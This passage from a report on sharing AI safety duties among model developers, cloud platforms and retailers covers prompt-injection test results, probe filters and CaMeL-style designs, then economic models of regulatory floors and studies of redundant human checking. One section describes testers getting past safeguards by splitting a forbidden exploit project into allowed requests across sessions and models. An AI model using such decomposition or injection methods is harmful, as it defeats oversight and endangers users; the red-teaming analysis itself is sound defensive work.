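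OpenAI publishes figures from its own tests, which are not comparable with Gray Swan's. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed against about 0.05 percent of attacks that came directly from a user, and against 3.77 percent of those placed in material it read through a tool. The retailer's agent reads such material every time it opens an email.

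Anthropic also ran tests with its injection probes switched on and off. These probes inspect what a tool returns, such as the contents of a file, before the model acts on it. In the hardest test, Gray Swan trained an attacking program on 40 coding tasks and then gave it 200 tries at each:

| Model | Tries that succeed, probes off | Tries that succeed, probes on | Share of successes remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
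| Claude Opus 5 | 90.9% | 18.2% | 20% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.9% | 34.1% | 39% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.9% | 12.8% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.5% | 15.8% | 81% |

The probes removed four-fifths of the successful attacks for Opus 5 but only a fifth for Sonnet 5. If the probes and the models missed attacks independently, those shares would be the same. The probes probably just work poorly with Sonnet 5. Attacks subtle enough to fool Sonnet 5 might also tend to fool the probes, but that would not easily explain why the probes removed even less, about 7 percent, when Sonnet 5 worked without its usual reasoning step and the attacker succeeded twice as often. A cloud company therefore could not assume that a filter that works well with one model will work as well with another.

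Without probes, Opus 5 looks far weaker than Sonnet 5, but with them it looks nearly as strong. A developer whose probes are this effective has less reason to spend money on training, much as in the three-layer arithmetic. Spending less on training is harmless while the probes are on, but a customer who runs the same model without them gets the 90.9 percent result.

### When one safeguard undoes another

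In the same test, the hacking filter, a safeguard against jailbreaks, made the agent easier to hijack by prompt injection. When the filter flags a request to Fable 5.1, an older model, Opus 4.8, takes over. This happened with about 64 percent of requests. The attacks succeeded only on these requests, never on the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

The diverted requests may have contained the more dangerous attacks, so the comparison could be slightly unfair to the older model. Anthropic still attributes almost all the difference in robustness between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 to these diversions, and says it is working on how its filters affect one another. On Gray Swan's larger set of attacks, the diversions made no difference.

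Here one company owned both safeguards and tested them together. If a cloud company owned the hacking filter and the developer owned resistance to injection, each could pass its own test while the product remained vulnerable. This interaction caused successful attacks, whereas Yang's useless pattern pack wasted money. Holding both companies responsible for hijacked agents would give each a reason to look for such problems.

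### Attackers who keep trying

The probes cut the attacker's success rate per try against Fable 5.1 by more than three-quarters. But an attacker who can send 200 emails needs only one to work, so the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 tasks, compared with 38 without probes.

Repeating an attack helps the attacker less when the tries fail for the same reason. In an easier version of the test, 2.05 percent of tries succeeded against Fable 5.1 with probes on. If every try in every task had that chance independently, the attacker would have succeeded in about 98 percent of the tasks after 200 tries. It succeeded in 45 percent, so some tasks were much harder to attack than others. Although the defender is worse off when different layers miss the same attacks, it benefits when an attacker's repeated attempts against one layer tend to succeed or fail together.

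Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the exact set-up they are attacking and risk detection with each attempt. That risk exists only if the cloud company or the retailer watches for failed attempts. Such monitoring could deny the attacker most of the 200 tries, which might help more than another small improvement in the filter.

For agents that operate a computer through its screen, models have improved so much that probes now add no measurable protection. VentureBeat reported that attackers succeeded within 200 tries in 78.6 percent of tests against Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, without safeguards and in 57.1 percent with them. In a similar test in September, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in two of 14 tasks, with or without probes.

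These results are compatible with the National Cyber Security Centre's (NCSC's) view that developers may never eliminate prompt injection. A model that resists nearly every known attack can still fail against a stronger attacker, as Fable 5.1 did in the coding test. In the NCSC's post, which Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* dates to 8 December 2025, David C called injection a "residual risk" that no product or appliance can fully remove, and told designers to assume that a model is "inherently confusable". They should plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

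### Limiting what an injected agent can do

CaMeL, a design that turns a user's command into a small program, follows this advice. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains that it uses two language models, one that writes the program from the user's request alone and another that reads emails and web pages but cannot use any tools. Ordinary software runs the program and checks a security policy before every action. If a hostile email supplies a new address for the customer records, the software can refuse to send them there, even though the email has manipulated the model that read it.

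*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks, with comparable task performance. But in *AutoDojo* (2026), a later benchmark that generates its own attacks, a GPT-4o-mini agent under this type of design resisted every attack and completed only 26 percent of its tasks when not under attack. With the newer GPT-5.4-mini, the agent completed 53 percent, and 1.8 percent of attacks succeeded. How much such a design reduces task performance clearly depends on the model.

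CaMeL also depends on whoever makes the agent's tools. The planning model has to write its program before it sees what a tool returns, so it needs an exact description of the result in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to groups of agents, had to add these descriptions to two benchmarks before agents could do reasonable work, and describes this as a modest, one-time job. If the retailer's tools come with the cloud company's platform, the cloud company can do that job once for all its customers. Otherwise, each retailer would have to repeat it.

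Filters can also make an agent less useful. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), an agent running on GPT-4o completed 61 percent of its tasks while under attack and 32 percent after the researchers added an injection detector. Repeating the user's request raised the figure to 70 percent. The detector probably removed information the agent needed along with the attack. By contrast, limiting the addresses to which the retailer's agent may reply would barely reduce its usefulness, because it doesn't need to write to anyone else.

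Some proposals would restrict agents too much for most businesses. According to The Record, David C mentioned one fix that its author admitted would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". A retailer whose only option was such a design might reasonably choose to have no agent.

When an agent has a narrow job, the application builder, such as a retailer, can prevent the damage from prompt injection with the least effort, by limiting what the agent can do. The model developer could put a great deal of effort into training and still leave a few attacks that work. If the retailer's limits are tight enough, this is a best-shot case, in which the strongest defence determines the overall protection, and the other layers matter mainly when the retailer has forgotten something.

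The builder of a coding or browsing assistant cannot list the permitted actions beforehand without ruining the product, because a user may ask it to open any file or visit any site. Protection therefore depends mostly on the model's training and the platform's probes, and it is closer to total effort, with some overlap. In Anthropic's browser test, attackers succeeded in 2.64 percent of tries against Fable 5.1 alone and in none when the company switched on both its probes and a second filter that checks the agent's actions. Anthropic says an attack would have to defeat the two filters independently. But it switched them on together and used attacks developed against an older model, so the test cannot show how independent they are or how well they would work against attackers who adapt.

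Giving one layer all responsibility for injection across every kind of agent would be a mistake. Making the application builder responsible would suit the retailer but place too heavy a burden on a company selling a browsing assistant. If the developer were responsible instead, the retailer would have little reason to add an address rule, even though it costs far less than better training.

### Account-level abuse

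Filters that read one exchange at a time can't detect some misuse. A person can break a forbidden project into harmless-looking pieces, spread them over many conversations and assemble them afterwards.

Testers from Trajectory Labs, a company hired by Anthropic, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to use Fable 5.1 to reproduce attacks on software flaws that were already public. The safeguards blocked requests that stated this aim. In ten sessions, the testers split the work into requests that Anthropic's policy allows, such as those for small utilities or explanations of a type of flaw. Six of those sessions produced no working attack. The other four produced one, but only with a second, less capable model supplying the critical steps. Anthropic expects that such weaker models could produce comparable results unaided, so Fable 5.1 may have added little.

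Filters strict enough to prevent this would also block the explanations and utilities that honest programmers ask for. A company that can connect an account's requests over time has more information for judging them. It can also decide in advance whom to trust. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes this arrangement for the company's newest models. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, the same model with looser safeguards.

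The company that holds the user's account can prevent this abuse most cheaply, whichever layer it occupies. That company is the developer if the user signs up with the developer, or the cloud company if a business rents the model from one. Either company already has the user's payment details and usage records, so watching for patterns of abuse costs it less than it would cost anyone else.

A single owner per account makes sense, but it does not solve the problem industry-wide, because an abuser who loses one account can open another with a different provider. Trajectory Labs' testers moved between two models within one project. Protection depends largely on the provider with the weakest checks, and extra effort by the most careful provider may only send abusers to a competitor. Providers would have to share warnings or meet a common minimum standard to change that.

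Visitors to the retailer's chat window may not need an account, and the developer or cloud company may see their messages only as traffic from the retailer. If it suspends the retailer's account, it also cuts off every honest customer. The retailer can limit each visitor itself, or pass along an anonymous identifier for each visitor so that the company running the model can block individual abusers.

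## Whether a duty on one layer makes another cut back: two models of the AI supply chain

A law could require the retailer to ensure its AI agent meets a minimum level of safety, whatever model the agent runs on. The model developer might then leave more of the work to the retailer. Two recent economic analyses disagree about how much harm this can do. In one, a weak requirement can leave the agent less safe than it would have been with no requirement, while in the other, requirements never lower safety.

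Both analyses treat safety as a single quantity. A developer supplies some of it first, and another company then adds to it. Neither analysis includes a separate platform, so in this section the developer sells directly to the retailer.

### A developer that moves first

The prediction of backfiring comes from Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. A general-purpose developer brings a product's safety up to s₀. A specialist, here the retailer, adapts the product and raises its safety to s₁. Customers pay more for a safer product, so revenue is r × s₁. The developer gets a share δ of it and the retailer gets the rest. Their profits are

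developer: δ × r × s₁ − c₀ × s₀²

retailer: (1 − δ) × r × s₁ − c₁ × (s₁ − s₀)²

Each company's cost rises with the square of its contribution, so doubling the contribution quadruples the cost. The retailer stops adding safety when a little more would cost as much as its share of the extra revenue. It reaches that point after adding (1 − δ) × r / (2 × c₁), regardless of how much the developer added before it.

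Suppose r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1, the two companies split revenue evenly, and money is in millions of dollars. With no rule, the developer and the retailer each add 0.25, so safety is 0.5. Each company receives $250,000 in revenue, spends $62,500 and keeps $187,500. The developer has no reason to add less. If it added nothing, the retailer would still add only 0.25, and the developer's profit would fall to $125,000.

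Now a regulator requires the retailer's product to reach a safety level of 0.4, which is below the 0.5 the two companies were already achieving. If the developer does nothing, the retailer must now supply the whole 0.4 itself, and safety drops to that level. The developer's revenue falls from $250,000 to $200,000 and its costs fall to zero, so it earns $12,500 more than before.

Total spending rises from $125,000 to $160,000 because one company does all the work, and each extra unit of protection costs it more than the last. Measured by spending, the companies make more effort, but customers get less protection. The retailer is left with a profit of $40,000.

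### How weak a floor has to be

In this example, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety. Below 0.375, the floor has no effect because the developer would lose too much revenue by giving up its safety effort. Above 0.5, the floor exceeds what the companies would have done anyway, so it cannot lower safety. The most harmful floor is therefore just above 0.375, where it reduces customers' protection by about a quarter.

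Laufer and colleagues proved that at least one floor backfires whenever costs are quadratic and both companies get part of the revenue. Their proof uses floors just below the unregulated level of safety. At such a floor, the developer can cut its contribution substantially, and the retailer has to make up nearly all of the difference. Final safety, and with it revenue, falls only slightly, so the developer saves more than it loses.

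A developer with a large share of revenue has more room to do this because it was doing most of the safety work to begin with. With a share of 20 percent, only floors between 0.45 and 0.5 backfire, but with 80 percent the range widens to between about 0.30 and 0.5.

The result is weaker if the companies can renegotiate their shares once they know the rule. An early version of the article works through a floor of 0.49 with shares that maximise the companies' joint profit. The developer gets about 88 percent of the revenue and still contributes 0.245, so safety falls only from 0.5 to 0.49. By the same formulas, a floor of 0.4 would not lower safety, because the companies would make more profit by agreeing on a share just under 40 percent for the developer, at which giving up is no longer profitable.

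In a later version, Laufer and colleagues fixed the revenue share and let both companies invest in performance as well as safety. Backfiring still occurred whenever the market would have produced some performance and some safety without regulation, unless investing in one made the other much more expensive. In one illustration, a developer supplied its model to healthcare providers, law firms and financial services firms. Setting the same safety floor for all three kinds of specialist made all three products less safe.

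### Floors on both companies

A floor on the developer alone never backfires in this analysis. If the developer has to reach 0.3, the retailer still adds its 0.25, and safety rises to 0.55.

Adding a floor for the developer doesn't always make up for a weak floor on the retailer. If the retailer must reach 0.4 and the developer 0.1, the developer cuts back to 0.1 and still earns slightly more than it did with no rule. If the developer's floor is raised to 0.2, cutting back to the floor is no longer profitable, so the developer returns to 0.25. A requirement below the developer's voluntary level can help because it stops the developer from exploiting the retailer's requirement.

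Stronger minimum safety requirements for both companies can make everyone better off. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the finished product 1, each company contributes 0.5, safety doubles, and each earns $250,000 instead of $187,500. The companies could not have arranged this by a simple promise, because once the developer had contributed 0.5, the retailer would have earned more by adding only 0.25, leaving the developer with $125,000. Regulation assures each company that the other will do its share, which is why Laufer and colleagues suggest that companies might sometimes ask for it.

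The last two rows of the table reach the same level of safety in different ways. In every row the companies split revenue evenly.

| Floors | Developer adds | Retailer adds | Safety | Total spending | Developer's profit | Retailer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | $125,000 | $187,500 | $187,500 |
| Retailer 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | $160,000 | $200,000 | $40,000 |
| Retailer 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1 | $586,000 | $414,000 | $0 |
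| Developer 0.5, retailer 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | $500,000 | $250,000 | $250,000 |

A strict minimum safety standard for the retailer alone raises safety. The developer then contributes just enough to keep the retailer in the market and takes all the profit, so the retailer gains nothing from staying in business. The rule also costs more, and judging it only by the product's safety would miss both effects.

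### Firms that pay for accidents

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, reached the opposite conclusion about weak floors. In this analysis, one provider, the equivalent of the developer, supplies an AI model to several competing firms. Tsoy's example is travel agencies whose customer-service chatbots might give unqualified legal advice to a customer cancelling a booking. Such accidents cost the agency money through penalties or a damaged reputation, but cost the provider nothing directly.

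The provider first chooses how much safety training to do. It then negotiates an access fee with each firm. Each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own use, and finally the firms compete for customers. Tsoy measures safety training in units of data. A firm that adds k units to a provider's n units has an effective total of

k + n^ρ

where ρ, a number between 0 and 1, is lower when the provider's general data suits the firm's own tasks less well. More data makes accidents rarer, but each further unit helps less than the one before. Each unit costs the firm the same amount, λ.

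The firm keeps adding data until another unit would save it only λ. It therefore has a target for the total, T, and supplies whatever the provider has not:

k = max(0, T − n^ρ), where T = (β × b × A / λ)^(1/(1+β))

Here b is the size of the accident costs that training can remove, β is how quickly training removes them, and A is how strongly the firm's profit responds to its costs.

Suppose, in an invented case, that β is 1, ρ is ½, a unit of the firm's data costs $1,000, and b × A is $400,000. Remaining accident costs are then $400,000 divided by the effective total, and the firm aims for an effective total of 20. If the provider collects 64 units, it contributes the square root of 64, or 8, and the firm adds 12. If the provider instead collects 256 units, its contribution rises by 8 to 16, and the firm cuts its own by the same amount, to 4.

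This is complete crowding out, but it doesn't reduce protection. The total stays at 20 until the provider does everything itself, then rises if the provider does more. When a firm does less because its supplier has done more, its customers are no worse off, and the same protection may cost less.

### Why the provider may do too little

The provider doesn't pay for accidents, but it still gains from preventing them because a firm that needs to spend less on its own safety can afford a higher fee. The provider gets part of that saving when the two negotiate the fee.

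Suppose eight firms buy the model for a flat subscription, the provider gets half of what each firm gains from using it, and a unit of data costs the provider $250. The provider then does best by collecting 64 units. Going from 64 to 256 would save the eight firms $64,000 in total, but it would cost the provider another $48,000, and the provider would recover only half of the saving, $32,000.

The firms would pay for the extra work if they could act together. In Tsoy's analysis, they negotiate separately, after the provider has chosen its investment, so none of them offers to. This wastes money but doesn't reduce protection, because the provider and the firms spend about $112,000 to reach a level they could have reached for about $96,000.

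With many more firms, the provider's underinvestment does lower safety. If 40 firms bought the model and the other numbers stayed the same, the provider would contribute about 25 and the firms nothing. If the provider received all of the firms' savings, it would contribute about 32.

Competition has the opposite effect. A travel agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and wins customers, but the gain from those customers comes at its rivals' expense. Tsoy therefore found that competing firms invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits, though customers may benefit from the extra safety. With eight firms selling moderately similar products (a substitutability of 0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), the formulas put each firm's target at about 1.8 times the level that would maximise the industry's profits.

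### Why floors don't backfire here

In the eight-firm example, requiring the firms to reach a total of at least 16 changes nothing, because they already reach 20. Raising the minimum to 25 makes each firm contribute 17 units instead of 12, while the provider still contributes 8. If the rule instead requires the provider to contribute 12, each firm cuts its contribution from 12 to 8, and the total stays at 20.

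| Rule | Provider contributes | Each firm adds | Protection | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 12 | 20 | $112,000 |
| Firms must reach 16 | 8 | 12 | 20 | $112,000 |
| Firms must reach 25 | 8 | 17 | 25 | $152,000 |
| Provider must contribute 12 | 12 | 8 | 20 | $100,000 |

The duty on the provider reduces the firms' own work by a third, but it also saves $12,000 because the provider's data serves all eight firms. Someone who measured only the firms' spending would wrongly conclude that the rule had made them careless.

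When the provider makes all the safety effort, a floor on the firms can even lead it to do more. With 40 firms and a floor of 28, the provider would raise its contribution from 25 to 28, because closing the gap once takes less effort than having each of the 40 firms close it separately.

Tsoy assumes that a regulator can measure safety and enforce the floor perfectly. A very strict floor could drive the provider out of the market or persuade firms not to use AI. The analysis covers ordinary errors that become rarer with more training data, and leaves out catastrophic risks.

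### Where the two analyses part

The retailer in the first analysis adds a fixed amount of safety, while the firms in the second add only enough to reach a target. Each unit of safety earns the retailer the same revenue, and each additional unit of its own work costs more than the last, so it adds the same amount whatever the developer did. The firms pay the same for every unit of work, but each unit of safety saves them less than the one before, so they do less work when the model is already safer.

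A floor therefore lets the developer drop work that the retailer must then replace, whereas nobody would replace it without the floor. The firms in Tsoy's model replace whatever the provider drops even without a floor, as the retailer did in Varian's game where the cloud company moved first, so a floor at or below the firms' target makes no difference.

Tsoy attributes the disagreement to the earlier work's quadratic costs and to its not modeling competition and bargaining directly. Of these, bargaining seems to matter most. One can check this by keeping all of Laufer and colleagues' costs and revenues and changing only when the companies agree on payment.

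Suppose the developer does its safety work first. The two companies then agree on a flat fee that evenly splits what the retailer expects to earn after paying for its own safety work. The retailer now keeps all extra revenue, so with no rule it adds 0.5. The developer still adds 0.25, so safety is 0.75, and the developer again earns $187,500.

A floor of 0.6 on the retailer would be 80 percent of the unregulated level, just as 0.4 was 80 percent of 0.5. If the developer did nothing, the retailer would have to spend $360,000 to reach 0.6, leaving only $240,000 to divide. The developer's half would be $120,000, well below what it was earning, so the developer doesn't cut back and safety stays at 0.75.

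The same reasoning applies to any weak floor. A floor can only reduce the total the companies divide, so a developer that gets a fixed share of that total gains nothing by leaving the retailer with more expensive work. Under a revenue share agreed in advance, by contrast, a developer that does less safety work raises the retailer's costs but keeps the same income. A weak floor can therefore backfire only if the developer can pass that cost on to the retailer.

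Changing only the costs while keeping a fixed revenue share is less reliable. A weak floor then has no effect as long as the firms are adding to the developer's effort. But if the developer was doing more than the firms would have done on their own, a floor slightly below the developer's level could still let it stop and leave the firms to meet the requirement.

Competition between firms, by contrast, raises their targets but does not determine whether a floor backfires. In the worked example, the developer had only one customer, and changing the timing of the payment was enough to change whether the floor backfired.

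### Which is closer to real safety work

Topping up better describes how much a downstream company does. As in the earlier three-layer arithmetic, a retailer whose model resists nearly everything has less to gain from a second filter, and will probably buy a cheaper one or none. Tsoy's analysis includes this diminishing benefit, which is missing from an analysis where each unit of safety always earns the same revenue.

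Constant costs are less realistic than rising ones, because companies usually take the cheap steps first. Once the retailer has its address rule, the next best precaution might be paying an employee to read every reply. If costs rise this way and benefits also diminish, the retailer replaces some but not all of what the developer drops. Without a floor, the developer's cuts would therefore still reduce its own revenue a little, and a weak floor could still backfire under a payment agreed in advance.

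How much a downstream firm's safety costs affect the developer depends on whether the firm can negotiate its price. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) describes developers that charge downstream firms by volume, both for adapting a model and for running it. A small retailer pays the list price and can't get a discount because this year's model needs more guardrails than last year's, so its extra costs affect the developer only if it leaves or uses the model less. A bank or a large cloud company that negotiates its own contract is closer to the firms in Tsoy's analysis.

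Even a large customer can bargain over safety only if it can observe how safe the model is. Before agreeing on a fee, the firms in Tsoy's model know how much training the provider has done. In practice, a buyer has to rely on published test results, such as Gray Swan's, and any tests it can run itself. A developer that neglected something those tests don't cover could keep charging the same fees, at least until the first serious incident.

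A retailer can also switch to another developer, which neither main analysis allows. Tsoy argues in an extension that competition between providers would lower fees and leave investment unchanged. But a firm that uses a model whose weights anyone can download, with no further safety training from its supplier, has to reach the target alone. In the 40-firm example it would stop at 20, below the 25 that a commercial provider would have supplied.

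Both analyses also assume that the developer and the downstream company supply the same thing. This fits training data and, to some extent, filters. It doesn't fit a limit on which customer records an agent may open, because the developer can't supply that limit through training. Neither analysis includes an attacker who looks for neglected controls. Laufer and colleagues also note that a specialist's changes can weaken a model's existing safety training, but in their analysis the specialist can only add to it.

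For companies like the retailer, the most likely result is partial crowding out, where a duty on one layer leads the other to do somewhat less but protection usually still rises or stays the same. Backfiring is most plausible when a weak rule covers only the finished product, the developer sells on fixed terms to many small businesses, and those businesses cannot tell how safe the model is.

The victims of jailbreaks are often strangers to both companies, so their losses reduce neither the revenue in the first analysis nor the fees in the second unless the law makes one of the companies pay. Without such a law, the market may provide so little safety that even a modest floor exceeds the unregulated level, and a floor above that level cannot backfire.

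### When the user can put the tool down

A duty on the downstream party can also make the upstream company do more. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (Luan, Singh and Dai, 2026) studies this in medicine, where a US rule bars healthcare providers that receive federal funds from discriminating through the algorithms they use. In the paper's model, a company designs a diagnostic AI for two groups of patients, and accuracy is more expensive for one of them, the disadvantaged group. A physician who follows a wrong recommendation for a patient in that group pays a penalty if the AI is less accurate for the group.

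A small penalty leads the physician to consult the AI less often for the disadvantaged group, which doesn't help those patients. As the penalty grows, the developer stands to lose more business. Although the duty falls entirely on the physician, the developer then puts more of its investment into accuracy for the disadvantaged group, or makes the AI equally accurate for both groups, and the physician starts using it again.

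The specialist in Laufer and colleagues' model has no other product, so it stays as long as it makes any profit, and the developer can shift costs onto it until that profit runs out. A physician can easily treat one patient with the AI and the next without it, which gives the physician more power over the AI's supplier. A retailer that could easily send difficult emails to an employee instead of the AI would have similar power.

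Luan and colleagues also found that a duty on the developer can backfire. If the company must make the AI equally accurate for both groups, it may lower accuracy a good deal for one and raise it only modestly for the other. Because insurers pay physicians for using the AI, physicians may then use it in cases where it does harm, which can leave both groups worse off.

The downstream party's own effort also matters. De Chiara, Manna and Singh, in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, ask whether developers or operators should be liable when an AI system's hallucinations cause harm. They conclude that making operators liable can be desirable only if it leads them to monitor the system, and that the best rule may change as the technology improves. Holding the retailer liable for what the agent sends achieves little if the retailer's employees would still approve every request without reading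 it.

Operators can also free ride on one another's monitoring. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) points out that one company's checking produces tools and shared knowledge that help all the others.

### Moving liability without moving effort

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that when several parties can each reduce a harm, exempting one of them from liability can lead that party to underinvest. The provider in Tsoy's model has no liability and does underinvest, so making it pay for some of the accidents seems an obvious remedy.

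In Tsoy's analysis, the remedy doesn't work if the law only divides existing liability between the provider and the firms. The provider raises its fees enough to cover its new costs, and the firms can afford the increase because they now pay less for accidents. Both invest exactly as much in safety as before and earn the same profits. If this were accurate, the choice of which layer to hold liable would affect only prices.

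The conclusion depends on strong assumptions. Here Tsoy assumes that the provider and each firm bargain over the firm's safety work as well as the fee, so the provider can insist on precautions and the firm can charge for taking them. Holmstrom's team members, who could not observe one another's effort, could not bargain over it in this way. A retailer that accepts a developer's standard terms similarly has little chance to bargain over safety work.

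Adding new liability has a different effect from dividing existing liability. It leads to more safety investment if most of the new costs are avoidable. If most of them would occur whatever the companies did, the liability mainly makes AI less profitable, so the companies use less of it and have less reason to invest in its safety.

### A legal floor and an accountability table

None of these results applies directly to CoSAI's framework. The floor in Laufer and colleagues' analysis is a minimum level of safety for the finished product, enforced by a penalty too large for the retailer to ignore. The developer can do less because it knows the retailer has to make up the difference.

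An accountability table gives no such guarantee, because it sets neither a level of safety nor a penalty. If the developer cuts back on training, the table doesn't oblige the retailer to add anything. The retailer can correctly say that its own controls are in place and that the model's resistance to prompt injection is someone else's job. If the retailer adds nothing, the developer's cutback lowers both safety and the developer's revenue, as it would with no rule.

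A table could act as a floor if a contract or a regulator attached standards to it, but the outcome would depend on where those standards applied. Separate standards for the developer's training and the retailer's limits would resemble floors on both companies, the arrangement that did best in Laufer and colleagues' analysis. A single standard for the finished agent, for which only the retailer is responsible, would resemble the floor that backfires. Assigning each control to one owner is therefore safer than assigning the whole product to one owner, provided that the developer is among the owners and has a standard to meet.

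Economic analysis hasn't yet established what such a table should contain. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which models investment in AI agents, proposes one that makes the agent's provider liable for actions outside the user's authorisation and the platform liable for careless authentication. The proposal resembles the least-cost-avoider principle, but the paper acknowledges that its model doesn't single out any one liability rule.

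Laufer similarly cautioned in an essay for Fast Company Middle East, written after the backfiring article appeared in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, that the analysis does not measure the effect of any existing law. It also does not establish whether policymakers should use liability, audits, taxes or something else, he wrote.

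## Whether people do less when others check the same thing

One argument for giving each control a single owner is that people check less carefully when somebody else checks the same thing. Psychologists call this social loafing, which means putting less effort into a task in a team than one would alone. If it affects the engineers who maintain email filters, two companies that are both responsible for a filter may each neglect it.

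Loafing does not necessarily make customers less safe, because their safety depends on how much the pair catches together. Suppose someone working alone catches half of all malicious emails, and each member of a pair catches a quarter fewer, or 37.5 percent. If the two miss emails independently, together they catch 61 percent. Under the same assumptions, a person working alone would catch more than the pair only if that person caught more than 89 percent.

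### How a second checker can make things worse

Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, modelled a team of n people who each look for an error in a system. If they all miss it, the system crashes and every member pays the full penalty B. The chance that there is an error is π₀, and member i misses it with probability πᵢ. Each member chooses πᵢ to make

π₀ × π₁ × π₂ × … × πₙ × B + c(πᵢ)

as small as possible, where c is the cost of checking. When everyone behaves alike, each person stops where a little more care would cost as much as it saves:

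π₀ × πⁿ⁻¹ × B = −c′(π)

Each added colleague makes it more likely that someone else will catch the error, so each person gains less from checking and puts in less effort. Making each company face the whole loss, which was Holmstrom's answer to free riding, does not prevent this, because Cheng's team members already face the whole penalty and still put in less effort.

Cheng proved that a larger team lowers the risk of a crash only if the marginal cost of care has an elasticity above 1, meaning that it rises by more than 1 percent when a person's miss rate falls by 1 percent. The table applies the model to three invented cost functions, with π₀ × B set at 10. In each case, a person working alone would miss 20 percent of errors.

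| Cost of checking, c(π) | Elasticity | Each of two people misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 × (1/π − 1) | 2 | 34% | 12% |
| −2 × ln π | 1 | 45% | 20% |
| 5 × (1 − π) − ln π | Below 1 | 65% | 43% |

If two people each still missed 20 percent, only 4 percent would get past both. In the middle row, halving one's misses always takes the same amount of effort, as in Varian's total-effort game, and adding the second person does not reduce the share that gets missed.

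In the bottom row, adding a second person more than doubles the risk, but a small change could reverse this. If one of the two became slightly more careful and missed 60 percent of errors, the other would do best to stop checking. The first, now working alone, would go back to missing 20 percent. Naming an owner would have the same result immediately. In the top row, however, naming an owner and removing the other person would raise the share of missed errors from 12 to 20 percent.

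The political scientist Scott Sagan had made a similar argument about nuclear sites. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to add guards at American nuclear facilities. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that extra guards could increase the danger in three ways. Guards might shirk because they relied on one another. One failure, such as a guard who helps the attackers, might defeat several protections at once. Managers who felt safer might take more risks. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system with a growing number of guards and found support for two of these mechanisms.

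*Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) reports an example from Sagan in which social loafing lowers each person's reliability by about 15 percent when another person joins. Crews of two or three are still more reliable than one person, and only larger crews become less reliable. If companies loaf at that rate, an AI product with three layers would still be more reliable than one with a single layer.

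### Watching an automatic controller

Cymek and colleagues had 36 people, nearly all students, run a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes. One of their three jobs was to verify 144 decisions by an automatic controller, which meant opening the raw data behind each decision. Some participants did this alone. Others believed that a partner was verifying the same decisions and that only the pair's combined result counted.

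People working alone fully checked 112 decisions on average, and people with a partner checked 85. Each pair covered 125 between them, counting every decision that at least one member checked. If both had kept to the solo rate and chosen decisions independently, they would have covered about 137, so loafing removed roughly half of the expected gain. The gain of 13 over working alone was not statistically significant, though an experiment this small could easily miss a real gain of that size. The controller never failed, so the experiment measured how much people checked, not how many failures they caught.

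In the two experiments in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018), participants with a partner found 25 percent fewer failures than participants working alone, and the pairs together did no better than one person. This is the clearest support for the claim that shared responsibility can cancel the benefit of a second check.

But when Cymek told some participants to expect feedback on their individual performance, they checked about as carefully as people working alone. Their pairs did better than individuals, even though neither person was the sole owner. The separate evidence that CoSAI asks for could likewise keep two owners from relying on each other.

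### Inspecting images one after the other

A retailer's engineers usually check an email after the cloud company's engineers do, and they may know what the filter decided. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) tested the effect of that knowledge in two experiments with about 60 people each. The experiments used 320 simulated mammograms with 36 hidden letter Es, and slight time pressure made the letters hard to find.

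In one experiment, the second inspector could not see what the first had marked, and neither inspector reduced their effort. Pairs found 71 percent of the targets, compared with 40 percent for people working alone.

In the other experiment, the second inspector saw marks that supposedly came from a colleague. A script had placed them, marking every target in the first three quarters of the images and none in the last quarter. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, first inspectors 8.9 and solo inspectors 7.6. The difference between second and solo inspectors was not statistically significant. In the last quarter, without marks, pairs still found 67 percent of the targets and solo inspectors 36 percent. Pairs also raised more false alarms over the whole experiment, 4.3 compared with 1.6 for solo inspectors.

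The pairs gained much more here than in the chemical plant, probably because there was more left for a second person to find. People working alone missed most of the Es but already checked 78 percent of the controller's decisions. Cymek also offered the plant's competing tasks as an explanation. In an earlier study with several tasks, second checkers who could see a reliable colleague's results cut their effort substantially, although pairs still caught more defects than individuals.

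The other checker can also be a machine. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, asked 42 students to look for 96 defects on images of circuit boards. One group worked alone, and the other received boards that a robot arm had apparently already inspected, with 91 of the defects marked. Of the five defects the robot missed, people who worked with it found 3.3 on average, and people who worked alone found 4.2.

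The people who worked with the robot searched for as long as the others and covered as much of each board, but they seem not to have paid full attention. A company that tracked only the hours its staff spent on review would not have noticed any loafing.

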